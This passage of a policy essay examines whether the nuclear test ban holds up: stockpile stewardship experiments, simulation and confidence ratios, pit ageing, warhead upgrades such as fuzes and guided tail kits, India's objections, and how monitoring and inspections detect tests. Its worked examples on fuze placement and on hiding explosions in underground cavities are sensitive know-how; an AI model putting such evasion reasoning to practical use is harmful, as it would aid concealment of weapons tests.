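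That experiment, Twin Peaks, was the 34th, according to *NNSA completes subcritical experiment at PULSE facility in Nevada* (2024) by the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American warhead programme. There has been at least one more since. Tri-Valley CAREs, which campaigns against Livermore's weapons work, found a reference to an experiment called Nob Hill in the agency's review of the laboratory for October 2024 to September 2025 (*What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*). Officials had planned an experiment for April 2025, but the agency would not say whether it had taken place, according to Exchange Monitor's *Trump* (2025). The agency plans to carry out three a year by the end of the decade.

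Cygnus cannot take clear images of the last stage of an implosion, when the plutonium is densest and which matters most for judging whether the primary will work. The billion-dollar equipment that von Hippel wrote about is meant to fill this gap. One machine, ZEUS, will produce the neutron bursts for the near-critical experiments he described and record the gamma rays from the resulting fissions. The other, a 400-foot accelerator called Scorpius, will take four X-ray images in quick succession near the end of the implosion, and experimenters will be able to use it on full weapon assemblies that stay subcritical. Its builders have to divide it into sections that fit in the mine's lift and expect to have it running in the early 2030s.

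### Laser fusion and simulation

None of these experiments reaches the temperatures of a nuclear explosion, but the National Ignition Facility at Livermore does, in a very small volume. Its 192 laser beams heat a metal cylinder, and the resulting X-rays crush a pellet of fusion fuel inside it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that on 7 April 2025 a pellet released 8.6 megajoules, the highest yield so far, after the lasers had delivered 2.08. The shot was lawful, although 8.6 megajoules is the energy in about two kilograms of TNT, slightly more than the four-pound limit that the United States once wanted for hydronuclear tests.

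Such shots show how materials behave at the pressures and temperatures inside an exploding weapon. They also produce an intense pulse of neutrons, like the one that would hit a warhead if another exploded nearby. In October 2025 experimenters exposed gram-sized samples from an old pit and a newly made one to such a pulse to learn whether the plutonium would survive it.

The 2002 committee thought the large machines would deepen scientific understanding and help the laboratories recruit, but warned that confidence in the stockpile should not depend on them. It worried that they might take money from surveillance and manufacturing, on which that confidence depended more directly.

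Each experiment tests part of the physics, and simulation codes combine the results to predict how a whole warhead would perform. Livermore's El Capitan became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024 and moved to classified weapons work in 2025. It can perform up to 2.79 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. In a day it can run 3,000 standard three-dimensional weapons problems, or 170 at high resolution.

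However, faster computers do not correct wrong equations, so the codes must be checked against data, and for a complete warhead the only such data come from past explosions. According to George Miller's *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025), designers did not understand all the physics during the testing years. (This Miller is a former director of Livermore, not the Pentagon's Franklin Miller.) They therefore adjusted numbers in a code until it reproduced a particular explosion, then used the adjusted code to predict the next one. Two tests of closely related weapons often needed different adjustments. Joseph Martz, a Los Alamos engineer whom Gibson quotes, calls testing "the world's biggest shortcut", because it let designers find out whether a weapon worked without knowing why.

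Since 1992 the laboratories have replaced many of the adjustments with measured properties of materials. They also solved the energy balance problem, a discrepancy dating from the 1960s in which energy seemed to go missing when designers simulated past tests. A modern code can match the test results for a broad category of warheads, such as all those with insensitive explosive, often with little adjustment. But no single approach can yet reproduce the whole archive of tests, so the codes must still contain some errors, and matching one family of weapons does not guarantee a good prediction for a design outside it.

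The archive is also the basis of the yearly assessment described below. Los Alamos National Laboratory keeps tens of millions of records in a classified library, and many of them exist nowhere else. In the laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence*, its assessment coordinator calls the library "the starting point every year."

### How the laboratories express confidence

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), which updated the 2002 study, lists an adequate ratio of margin to uncertainty among the requirements for confidence in a weapon. The margin, M, is the difference between a part's expected performance and the minimum acceptable performance. The uncertainty, U, is how far off that difference might be. If M/U is well above 1, the weapon should work even if the estimate is off by a good deal.

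Suppose that a primary should yield 10 units of energy and that the secondary needs at least 7 to ignite. (The numbers are invented, since the real ones are secret.) The margin is 3. Suppose also that errors in the code could shift the comparison by 1.2 units and that imperfect knowledge of plutonium could shift it by 0.9. If the two errors are independent, they combine as

U = √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5,

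and M/U is 2. The table follows this primary through its life.

| What happens | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warhead enters service | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ageing lowers the expected yield to 9.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| A subcritical experiment on old plutonium cuts that uncertainty from 0.9 to 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Technicians change the boost gas more often, which restores a yield of 10 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

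The experiment raised the ratio without altering the warhead. More subcritical experiments of the same kind could not reduce U below 1.2, because the code would still contribute that much even with perfect knowledge of plutonium. Better physics in the code could reduce U further, but showing that the improved code correctly predicts whole explosions would still require the archive.

Changing the boost gas increases the margin instead. The tritium in it has a half-life of about twelve years, so an old fill boosts less than a fresh one. The 2002 committee urged the government to increase margins by replacing the gas more often or changing its initial composition, because past tests had shown that these measures worked.

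The ratio also depends on numbers that may be wrong, such as the 7 in the example. The committee thought the most likely cause of serious failure was too little yield from the primary, but it said that in many cases the minimum yield was known only from "calculations of uncertain validity". Scientists can increase U to account for this kind of doubt, but they can't account for an effect that nobody has thought of.

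### How long a pit lasts

Ageing would matter most in the pit, which is also the hardest part to replace. Its plutonium-239 decays by emitting helium nuclei. Each decay knocks atoms out of place and leaves helium in the metal, which could gradually alter its density and strength. The 2002 committee reported that pits should last more than 50 years and that accelerated tests would soon give a firmer estimate. The United States made most of its pits before 1990, so if 50 years were the limit, the oldest would be reaching it about now.

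For the accelerated tests, the laboratories mixed plutonium-238, which decays much faster, into samples so that they accumulated decades of damage within a few years. JASON reviewed the results in 2006 and concluded that most types of primary had a minimum lifetime of more than 100 years as far as plutonium ageing was concerned. It saw clear ways to deal with the few that might fall short. In 2012 Livermore reported no unexpected ageing in samples aged to the equivalent of 150 years.

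Given these figures, a sudden loss of the stockpile is unlikely, but they do not measure how a century-old primary performs. Adding plutonium-238 speeds up radioactive decay but not every other process in the metal, and scientists rely on the codes to predict how changes in the metal affect yield. JASON sounded more concerned in 2019, when it said that ageing research had been given too little priority and advised the government to restart pit production as quickly as possible. Research has continued, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) says that subcritical experiments helped inform its judgement of pit ageing in the 2024 assessment.

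### Rebuilding and certifying

When inspectors find a worn part, the preferred remedy is to remake it exactly to the original specification. This can be difficult after forty years because suppliers have stopped selling some of the original adhesives and regulators now treat some of the original materials as hazardous. Substitutions that may be harmless individually might cause problems together, so the 2002 committee wanted the laboratories to document every departure from the original specification and consider its effect in combination with the others.

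In a life extension programme, the laboratories and factories refurbish all the warheads of one type. The most recent to finish, in December 2024, added at least 20 years to the service life of the B61-12 bomb, according to ExecutiveGov. (The next section deals with refurbishments that also raise a weapon's military capability.)

The main obstacle to such repairs has been manufacturing. In 2002 the United States could not make pits in large numbers and had no plans to. The committee thought this limited the deployment of more weapons of tested designs more than the lack of explosions did. Salem (2026), in *Williams*, reports that Los Alamos now aims to make 100 pits by December 2028. Without factories, a government that finds a fault through surveillance may be unable to correct it, and a nuclear test would not help it do so.

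This work informs a formal assessment each year. By law, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, must each send a judgement on the stockpile to the president and Congress. They must also consider whether any problem requires a nuclear test. Livermore completed its 30th assessment in the 2025 fiscal year, after a formal review in which it and Los Alamos examined each other's weapons. *The state of the nuclear stockpile* (Mason, 2021) describes the laboratory directors' part as a letter, completed each September, to the secretaries of energy and defense and the chair of the council that oversees nuclear weapons.

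None of these assessments has led to a test. In 2025 Sandia's director, Laura McGill, was "absolutely confident in the stockpile" (Sandia Lab News, *Labs Director 'absolutely confident in the stockpile'*, 2025). In May 2026, according to the Russian state agency TASS, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Senate committee that the laboratory leaders and Strategic Command had again certified the weapons as reliable. He added that the president might order a test for other reasons.

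### Whether it has been enough

The two national committees came to similar conclusions in 2002 and 2012. The first judged that surveillance, larger margins and the ability to remanufacture parts were together enough to maintain confidence in the existing weapons, and that this confidence was better justified technically than in 1992, when testing stopped. The second found the programme's technical capabilities better than the first had anticipated. It judged that life extensions were going well without tests and that this could continue into the foreseeable future, given enough money and a national commitment.

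The second committee also complained that surveillance in recent years had not produced the amount or kind of data that future assessments of ageing would need. The required funding is also substantial. For the 2026 fiscal year, the government requested $4.2 billion for the programme's research and engineering part alone, according to the Congressional Research Service.

These are expert judgements, and nobody has exploded an old warhead to check them. Mark Schneider, who argued for renewed testing in a September 2025 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, compares stewardship to putting a new aircraft into service without flight tests. George Miller replies that nuclear weapons never had the equivalent of an aircraft's test programme. Almost none of the tested devices were in the condition the military would have used them in, and the instruments recorded little of what happened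 inside. Certification always depended on expert judgement, and the evidence from laboratory experiments and simulation is now much better. He says that every ageing problem so far has posed minimal risk and that a test would not have reduced that risk much.

Miller argues persuasively that a successful test would add very little, but a single unexpected failure could show that the codes had missed something important. The record of past faults is somewhat reassuring. According to the 2002 committee, the failures that critics cite all appeared within three years of a weapon entering service, and almost all were either correctable without a test or due to inadequate testing during development. The present weapons passed that age long ago. The record is weaker evidence about faults that take fifty years to develop, and for those the case for doing without tests depends on surveillance and material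 studies.

Schneider also says that the laboratories have developed vested interests and that certification has become "a quasi-political exercise". Miller spent his career at Livermore, which published his paper, so he is not well placed to settle this. Strategic Command's separate assessment is a better safeguard, because its commander would have to rely on the weapons in a war. The two committees also agreed with the laboratories. But much of the evidence is classified, so the public has to take all of these people largely on trust.

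The harder doubt is whether stewardship will still work as warheads move away from the designs that were tested. Miller says it works as long as changes are "well grounded in the past nuclear test data base" and margins are sufficient. He says the warheads refurbished so far are no newer than a restored 1980s Chevrolet. But he also says the programme is beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from anything tested, though they remain within a range that designers explored well.

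The W87-1, due in 2033, is the first warhead that does not fit the old pattern neatly. It will be the first modern American warhead made entirely of new parts, though Exchange Monitor describes it as based on a previously tested design. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory may want to go further. It says that life extensions "are not enough" and that its tools have enabled the laboratories to certify "all-new weapons" with confidence. The 2002 committee had said that the laboratories could not certify a new nuclear design without testing unless they accepted much lower confidence or went back to simpler types of weapon. The two statements are compatible if "all-new" means new copies of tested designs. If it means new designs, the laboratories are claiming more than either committee endorsed, and three decades of success with old designs are weak evidence for the claim.

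This also limits which countries could use the same approach. The 2012 committee thought the established nuclear powers could probably modify their weapons without explosions if they stayed within the range of their own past tests. That range is much wider for the United States, with 1,054 tests, than for North Korea, with six. North Korea could in principle build the same lasers and computers, but it would have few explosions to check its codes against. The second premise is therefore well supported for maintaining American warheads, though the method draws on decades of explosive testing, which the treaty now forbids.

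## Whether permitted work also improves weapons

The tools that help a laboratory confirm that an old warhead still works can also help it build a better one. The third premise is that permitted work does not provide the advantage the ban is meant to prevent. Whether this is true of the test ban depends on what counts as stewardship. Governments have used the word for at least four activities: remaking worn parts to the original specification to preserve a design, making a weapon safer, making it more effective against its targets, and designing a new one. All four are lawful as long as nobody causes a nuclear explosion.

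The physicist Richard Garwin favoured the treaty, but in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* (1997) he included weapons improvements in a list of activities it could permit. The list begins with maintaining and remaking existing warheads, followed by "product improvement", which includes getting more yield from the same weight as well as better safety and reliability. It ends with entirely new types, such as the X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion that the United States worked on in the 1980s for missile defence. Garwin doubted that states could get far with new types, but the treaty does not forbid them to try.

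The negotiators argued about this while drafting the preamble. The chairman's draft of May 1996 credited the ban with "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" and with ending the development of advanced new types. Thirteen non-aligned states wanted the ban to end qualitative improvement as well. Britain, France and the United States refused, and the final preamble keeps the weaker claim. Those three states therefore insisted on being free to improve old warheads, although many other governments had hoped the treaty would stop this.

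### India's case against the laboratories

India called for a halt to testing in 1954 and was enthusiastic when the treaty talks began in 1994. *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry, 1998) traces how India changed its mind. In June 1995 it proposed to ban any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing fissile or fusion material "by chemical explosive or other means". Cochran and Paine favoured a similar definition, but the words "or other means" would have extended India's version to laser fusion. In January 1996 India argued that the 1963 treaty had driven testing underground and that the new one should not drive it into laboratories. By the summer, according to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*, it wanted the word "explosion" removed from Article I so that the ban would cover subcritical experiments and even computer simulation.

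Other states had similar complaints. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the conference in June that the "technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" were shaping the treaty, and Iran's delegate objected to simulation and subcritical tests in the same session (United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks*, 1996). Egypt later called the text "yet another partial nuclear-test-ban treaty", according to a United Nations record of the General Assembly debate.

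India's most specific prediction, made in August 1996, was that subcritical testing, simulation based on past explosions and laser ignition "will lead to a fourth generation of nuclear weapons" without any explosive tests. Thirty years later no state is known to have built one. Garwin had explained that lasers were an unlikely route because a fusion release equal to ten tons of TNT has no military use if producing it takes a laser the size of a football field. He could hardly imagine a more wasteful way to pursue a bomb. He was less dismissive of machines that use chemical explosives to generate intense magnetic fields, which might one day be small enough to crush a fusion pellet in a weapon. So India was probably wrong about the weapon, at least so far, but right that the experiments would continue and that the states with the best laboratories would gain most from them.

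Mistry notes that the ban India wanted on subcritical and laboratory tests would be hard to verify even with intrusive inspections. India replied that the treaty's bans should not be limited to what can be verified. But this was a serious weakness, because a government that gave up simulation would have had no way to tell whether its rivals had done the same.

The objection also served India's own interests. India had conducted only one nuclear test, in 1974, and its government said in June 1996 that it could not accept any restraint on its capability while other countries kept their weapons. Mistry attributes part of the hardening of India's position to the election of May 1996, after which a weak coalition gained support by opposing an unpopular treaty. In May 1998 a new government carried out a series of tests and almost immediately offered to consider accepting some of the treaty's undertakings.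 By September the prime minister was promising that India would not delay the treaty's entry into force beyond the following year. The treaty's text had not changed, but India now had test data of its own. Sanctions and diplomatic pressure may also explain the new tone, and India has still not signed.

### The disarmament groups' case

American campaigners had made a related argument before the United States settled on zero yield. Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues (1995) wrote *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime* for Greenpeace and the Western States Legal Foundation, which wants to abolish nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states gave up nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers promised in return to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. The campaigners argued that a government that spends billions on replacing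 test explosions with laboratory experiments is not keeping that promise. They also expected that it would be less willing to reduce its arsenal to zero after such an investment.

Much of their evidence came from the American government. The Pentagon's 1994 review of nuclear policy told the Department of Energy to "maintain capability to design, fabricate and certify new warheads" without underground tests. A Sandia laboratory planning document called for continued development of advanced weapons that the country could produce quickly if the world became more threatening. These passages show that officials never meant stewardship to be only maintenance, though an order to keep a capability doesn't prove that the laboratories could certify a new design.

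Veiluva and colleagues also questioned the purpose of the work, arguing that a country which wants only to deter attack needs just a reasonable chance that its weapons will explode when it retaliates. They said precise guarantees of yield matter mainly to a country that plans to destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos, which implies striking first. Their argument is too strong, because a fault shared by every warhead of one type could also undermine retaliation. But the more confidence a government demands, the more research it can justify. If it wants near-certainty about yield, it can justify almost any experiment as maintenance.

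### What changed in weapons that nobody exploded

Critics most often cite the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. During its refurbishment, the United States fitted a new fuze, the part that controls when the warhead detonates. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017) argue in *How US Nuclear Force Modernization is Undermining Strategic Stability* that the government presented modernization to the public as safety and reliability work when it was adding military capability.

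As a simplified example, suppose that a warhead is falling at 30 degrees to the ground and will land 200 metres beyond a missile silo. Before landing, it will pass within 200 × sin 30° = 100 metres of the silo, at a height of about 87 metres. A fuze that can estimate the overshoot and detonate the warhead at that point, rather than on impact, halves the distance between the explosion and the silo. The distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so halving the distance has about the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight. Engineers can make this improvement without changing the nuclear parts, so the test ban does not hinder them.

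The B61-12 bomb gained accuracy differently, from a tail kit added during refurbishment that steers it. Earlier versions fell unguided. By the same cube-root rule, a bomb that lands half as far from its target needs about an eighth of the yield to do the same damage. Some people would call this an improvement in safety, because a smaller explosion spares more of the surroundings. Others worry that a president might be more willing to use such a bomb.

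A state can also change what the nuclear part of a warhead does if it stays close to designs it has tested. In 2020 the Pentagon confirmed that it had deployed the W76-2, a low-yield version of the submarine warhead. The W93, planned for submarines in the 2030s or later, has a new designation, and the National Nuclear Security Administration says it will draw on tested designs and need no test explosions. Supporters of the programme and campaigners who oppose it agree that the United States is building new warheads. Robert Peters (2026), in *America's Strategic Deterrent*, writes approvingly for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the country is "finally" doing so.

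Less is publicly known about Russian and Chinese designs. The National Research Council warned that experienced states could develop low-yield battlefield weapons by relying on their past tests. Peters stresses Russia's ten-to-one lead in such weapons and the speed of China's build-up, but these are complaints about the number of weapons. Under the treaty, a state can build as many copies of a tested warhead as it has material for.

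### Why new designs are a greater risk

John Holum, who ran the American arms control agency during the negotiations, said that maintaining existing designs was "a far cry from the confident development of new ones". He expected the ban to halt or severely constrain work on the X-ray laser, microwave weapons and several other projects. A laboratory can still design and even build a new warhead, but under the ban it cannot use test explosions to gain confidence in the design. In the testing years, the United States typically used about six explosions to develop each new model, and France reportedly used 22.

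If a manufacturing fault affects one warhead in ten, the other nine still work, but if a new design has a one-in-ten chance of containing a basic error, there is a one-in-ten chance that every copy will fail. A state that already has a proven warhead would be accepting that risk for a modest improvement in weight or yield. Garwin thought the United States was most unlikely to do so, and he considered even a change in manufacturing, such as casting plutonium parts instead of rolling them, not worth the risk.

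The National Research Council similarly judged that Russia and China were unlikely to be able to deploy new types of strategic weapon that went beyond their test experience without several multi-kiloton test explosions. Tests of that size would also be the hardest to hide.

For a country starting from nothing, the effect of the test ban depends on how advanced a weapon it wants. The table gives Garwin's estimates for a state that builds weapons secretly and cannot test them.

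| Weapon | Confidence without a test |
|---|---|
| Gun type, which fires one piece of uranium into another | Reasonable |
| Early implosion design with weapon-grade material | Somewhat less, and harder to build |
| Implosion design that uses less material | Falls as the design becomes more advanced |
| Boosted fission weapon | Lower still |
| Two-stage thermonuclear weapon | Very little |

The National Research Council was more pessimistic about the simplest weapons. It thought a country with a modest industrial base and enough fissile material could confidently build an unboosted weapon without testing it. If so, the test ban does little to stop a newcomer from getting a crude bomb, and the main obstacle is obtaining fissile material. The ban mainly keeps the newcomer from progressing to warheads light and powerful enough to rival those of the established powers.

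### The advantage of having tested

This arrangement favours the states that tested most, because they have the most data to check their simulations against. *CTBT remains an elusive goal*, from the Indian think tank the Observer Research Foundation, points out that all five recognised nuclear powers have continued to modernise in this way. But China has less data to work with, because it has carried out only about 45 tests, less than a twentieth of the American total. The National Research Council said that the treaty would allow the United States to develop any type of weapon it had tested before, including types no longer in its stockpile.

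A country's gains from permitted work depend on its funding as well as its past tests. Russia had a large test archive, but according to the Acronym Institute, Russian officials acknowledged in the 1990s that they lagged behind the United States in funding and facilities. They feared that they could not keep up if the Americans used stewardship to advance weapons science.

For the same reason, the United States has more to lose than its rivals if testing resumes. Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that other countries would follow an American test with their own and use them to catch up. An American official can reasonably treat this as an argument for the ban, but an Indian official in 1996 would have heard an admission that the ban preserves the American lead.

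### What the exemption bought

When Clinton announced the zero-yield decision in August 1995, he attached six safeguards that, according to the White House (1995), "define the conditions" for American entry into the test ban treaty. The government would fund stewardship, keep the weapons laboratories modern enough to attract good scientists, remain able to resume testing, improve its monitoring of other countries and gather more intelligence about their programmes. If officials could no longer certify the safety or reliability of a weapon type essential to deterrence, the president would be prepared, after consulting Congress, to withdraw from the treaty and test. The treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal, which is less time than the United States would need to prepare a test.

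The safeguards were partly meant to answer domestic opponents. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* called Clinton's decision unilateral nuclear disarmament, arguing that nobody could maintain a reliable stockpile without testing. The yearly assessments have not supported this claim, but in 1995 the government had no such record and offered funding instead. Garwin reported that stewardship would cost about $4.5 billion a year for the next five years.

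He also explained that much of this money was meant to preserve the ability to design, test and certify new weapons if the ban collapsed, not to maintain warheads. Only part of the work at the National Ignition Facility bore directly on the existing stockpile. The exemption therefore kept the forbidden capability in reserve, which reassured American senators and laboratory directors but gave other countries a reason to suspect that the ban was temporary.

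The exemption could have been limited to curatorship, Jonathan Katz's proposal that a state replace components on a fixed schedule and leave the designs alone. Garwin thought this reasonable if a country could afford it and managers were strict enough to prevent changes to parts that could not be tested, and he suggested that it might even cost less. Curatorship would have required working factories but far less new science. The safeguards emphasized science instead. As the National Research Council observed, they did not mention production, and they gave Congress no way to check whether the government was fulfilling them.

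How much the exemption weakened the ban depends on which improvements one cares about. It did not allow any state to field a radically new strategic weapon with confidence, and it gave newcomers very little. The third premise holds in those respects, but it fails for more accurate delivery, better fuzes and new versions of tested warheads, which can alter the military balance without a nuclear explosion. Even India's version of the treaty would not have prevented some of these gains, such as a steerable tail, which has nothing to do with nuclear testing. But the nuclear powers chose a broad research programme when they could have accepted a narrower one.

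Without some exemption for weapons research, though, there would probably have been no test-ban treaty. Concerns about reliability had already defeated Carter's attempt at one. Clinton's bargain brought the signatures of all five recognised nuclear powers and helped to sustain an American moratorium on testing that has lasted more than thirty years, but the Senate rejected the treaty and India refused to sign it.

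## What outside monitoring and on-site measurement can detect

Because the treaty permits so much weapons research, the nuclear powers still have plutonium, explosives and working tunnels at their test sites. The fourth premise is that rivals can tell whether an experiment there complies with the treaty. They can detect large explosions, often from thousands of kilometres away. But they can't tell from outside whether an experiment near the zero-yield limit complies, and the known alternatives require a state to let foreigners bring radiation detectors to some of its most secret experiments.

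### The monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) operates the International Monitoring System, which will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete, of which 307 were certified as of November 2025 (CTBTO, 2025). Seismic stations record waves in the ground. These recordings can usually distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction while an earthquake slides two blocks of rock past each other. Hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record sound in the air too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

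Only the radionuclide stations can prove that an explosion was nuclear. After an underground test, that proof usually depends on radioactive gases such as xenon seeping up through cracks in the rock. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) points out that if too little gas escapes from a small explosion, the state responsible could claim that the explosion was conventional. It would be harder to pass it off as mine blasting, because mining companies typically fire their charges in a rapid sequence that leaves a recognisable seismic pattern.

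Published figures for the network's sensitivity differ. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, says in *Less testing was a choice* that the network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, about three percent of the Hiroshima yield, and that it detected every test North Korea has declared. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold of 100 tons worldwide and less in some regions. According to the 2019 neutrino review, seismic stations can detect and identify explosions down to about a kiloton or below. The figures probably differ partly because identifying an explosion takes a clearer signal than detecting one, and because some regions have more stations nearby.

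Governments can add their own intelligence by placing seismic instruments closer to a rival's test site, photographing it from satellites and intercepting communications. Photographs may reveal preparations before a test, which a seismometer can't do, but permitted experiments also need tunnels and equipment. Satellite images like those CNN published in 2023, which showed increased activity at the Russian, Chinese and American test sites, therefore cannot show whether the next experiment will be subcritical. An intercepted message might, but governments rarely publish intercepts, so other countries have to take the accuser's word.

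### Hiding an explosion in a cavity

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude. One published relation for explosions in hard rock, based largely on Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y),

where Y is the yield in kilotons. For an event of magnitude 2.75, log₁₀(Y) = (2.75 − 4.45)/0.75 ≈ −2.27. The yield is then about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5 tons.

This assumes the device was in close contact with the rock. A state can weaken the signal by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. The hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, and if its pressure has fallen far enough, the rock springs back instead of crushing, so less of the energy goes into seismic waves. The United States tried this in 1966 with a 380-ton device in a salt cavity left by an earlier explosion of about 5 kilotons. The signal was about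 seventy times weaker than expected without the cavity. If a cavity makes an explosion register like one with a seventieth of its yield, a magnitude 2.75 event could come from an explosion of 5.4 × 70 ≈ 380 tons.

These figures are rough. Seismologists fitted the relation mainly to much larger explosions, and it may not hold for a few tons. If magnitude rose by 1 instead of 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield below a kiloton, the 5-ton estimate would become 20 tons. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5. Dry, porous rock absorbs more of the shock than hard rock does, so the same magnitude implies a larger explosion in porous rock.

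The 380-ton figure assumes that the cavity divides the effective yield by seventy. If it divides the ground motion by seventy instead, the magnitude falls by log₁₀(70) ≈ 1.85, and the same relation gives about 1,600 tons. A magnitude of 2.75 could therefore come from an explosion of anywhere from a few tons to more than a kiloton, depending on where it took place and how the tester prepared the site. The explosion could also be non-nuclear.

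On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions. The United States accuses China of setting off a decoupled explosion in June 2020, which China denies (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*). NNSA (2026) did not give the size of the Nevada charge, but the location, year and purpose match a shot described in *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), so it was probably that shot.

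The team planned to set off 13,580 kilograms of explosive in a dome-shaped chamber with a radius of 11 metres. In October 2023 it had detonated an identical charge in the same tunnel complex, packed in sand so that the shock passed into the rock. That explosion was equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, and instruments at least 250 kilometres away recorded it, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions*. A third shot is planned for 2027 in a chamber with a radius of only 3.8 metres, for partial decoupling. Since the charge and the surrounding rock are nearly the same each time, the team can attribute most of the difference between the signals to the chamber.

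The design also includes tracer gases among the explosives. The team can sample air in the tunnels and boreholes to learn how gas moves through rock that is less damaged because the explosion was muffled. Escaping gas might be the only evidence that a decoupled explosion was nuclear. NNSA says the data will help it check its models and refine its detection algorithms, but it released no measurements when it announced the shot. The scientists chose a site with a history of nuclear tests in similar rock, which should help them apply the results to nuclear explosions.

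Decoupling requires a lot of excavation. A chamber with the same proportions for a 380-ton explosion would need a radius of about 31 metres, and workers would have to dig out some 65,000 cubic metres of rock without attracting attention. A deeper chamber in stronger rock could be smaller. A state can probably hide a test of a few hundred tons this way, but higher yields require more digging, which makes the preparations easier to see by satellite.

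### Why a kilogram is out of reach

A hydronuclear experiment can go undetected even without a cavity to muffle it. The table applies the hard-rock relation to several yields, but the last row extrapolates far beyond the explosions used to derive that relation.

| Yield | Magnitude in hard rock | Significance of this yield |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tons | 4.2 | Network's threshold according to Floyd |
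| 100 tons | 3.7 | Worldwide threshold according to de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues |
| 5.4 tons | 2.75 | The example above |
| 1 ton | 2.2 | Often cited as the point below which a test is invisible to the network |
| 1 kilogram | About 0 | A hydronuclear experiment |

Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold change in ground motion, so the 100-ton explosion shakes the ground more than 5,000 times as much as the one-kilogram explosion. More sensitive instruments would not solve the problem, because a hydronuclear experiment also uses chemical explosive, which may well release more energy than fission does. Even a seismometer at the tunnel entrance would record much the same signal from a hydronuclear experiment as from a lawful experiment with slightly more explosive. If a steel vessel contains the debris, no radioactive gas reaches the air either.

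For outside monitoring, the fourth premise is therefore true of tests large enough to help develop advanced new weapons, unless a state goes to great trouble to hide them, but not of the smallest tests that the zero-yield standard forbids. Those smallest tests have limited military value, as the JASON panel argued in 1995. An undetectable violation can still do political damage, because a government that suspects its rivals of cheating can't check and the rivals can't prove their innocence.

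### Inspections on the ground

The treaty provides for inspections to settle doubtful cases. A state that suspects a nuclear explosion may request an inspection of the area, based on data from the network, its own technical intelligence, or both. The request needs at least 30 of the 51 votes on the CTBTO's Executive Council. Inspectors could then look around, use sensors and take samples, including by drilling, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains.

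Inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force, because until then no state has the right to demand one and the council that would approve it doesn't exist. For now, a state can invite visitors to its test site, but nobody can compel it to accept an inspection team. The CTBTO was able to build the monitoring network in advance because governments can host stations and share data voluntarily.

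The CTBTO has prepared for inspections by staging practice ones. The exercise in Namibia, scheduled from 10 October to 20 November 2026, is the third on this scale, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The organisers planned to ship about 150 tonnes of equipment. Floyd told Kommersant that one team plays the inspectors, another plays the inspected government, and others represent the countries that demanded the inspection. Summers and Bramnik, in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*, describe plans for a search area close to the treaty's maximum of 1,000 square kilometres.

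Such an exercise tests whether inspectors could find the site of a suspected explosion and collect evidence that would withstand challenge. It does less to prepare them for a hydronuclear experiment. A kilogram of yield inside a steel vessel leaves no collapsed cavity to drill into and perhaps no gas to sample. The seismic network would probably not give inspectors a location to start from, so the request for an inspection would have to rely on national intelligence. Even if the treaty were in force, its inspections would work best for explosions that the network can already detect or nearly detect.

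### Measuring whether an experiment stayed subcritical

States could instead agree to take measurements at declared experiments. In *Physics Today* in 2020, von Hippel proposed that they measure radioactivity in the containment vessel after a shot. Some of the neutrons from the fissions make atoms in the vessel's steel radioactive. More fissions leave more radioactivity, so inspectors could estimate the yield without seeing the device or attending the experiment.

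De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues studied a similar method by simulation. Fission leaves behind radioactive fragments, many of which emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. Some of these rays pass through the vessel wall, and a detector 20 centimetres away can record them. Inspectors would not know how thick the wall was, how much plutonium the experiment had used or exactly how long ago it took place, so the team simulated 66 million gamma-ray spectra with different values for these unknowns. It calculated the strength of 82 gamma lines in each spectrum relative to one from plutonium-239, then trained a machine-learning model to estimate the yield from those ratios.

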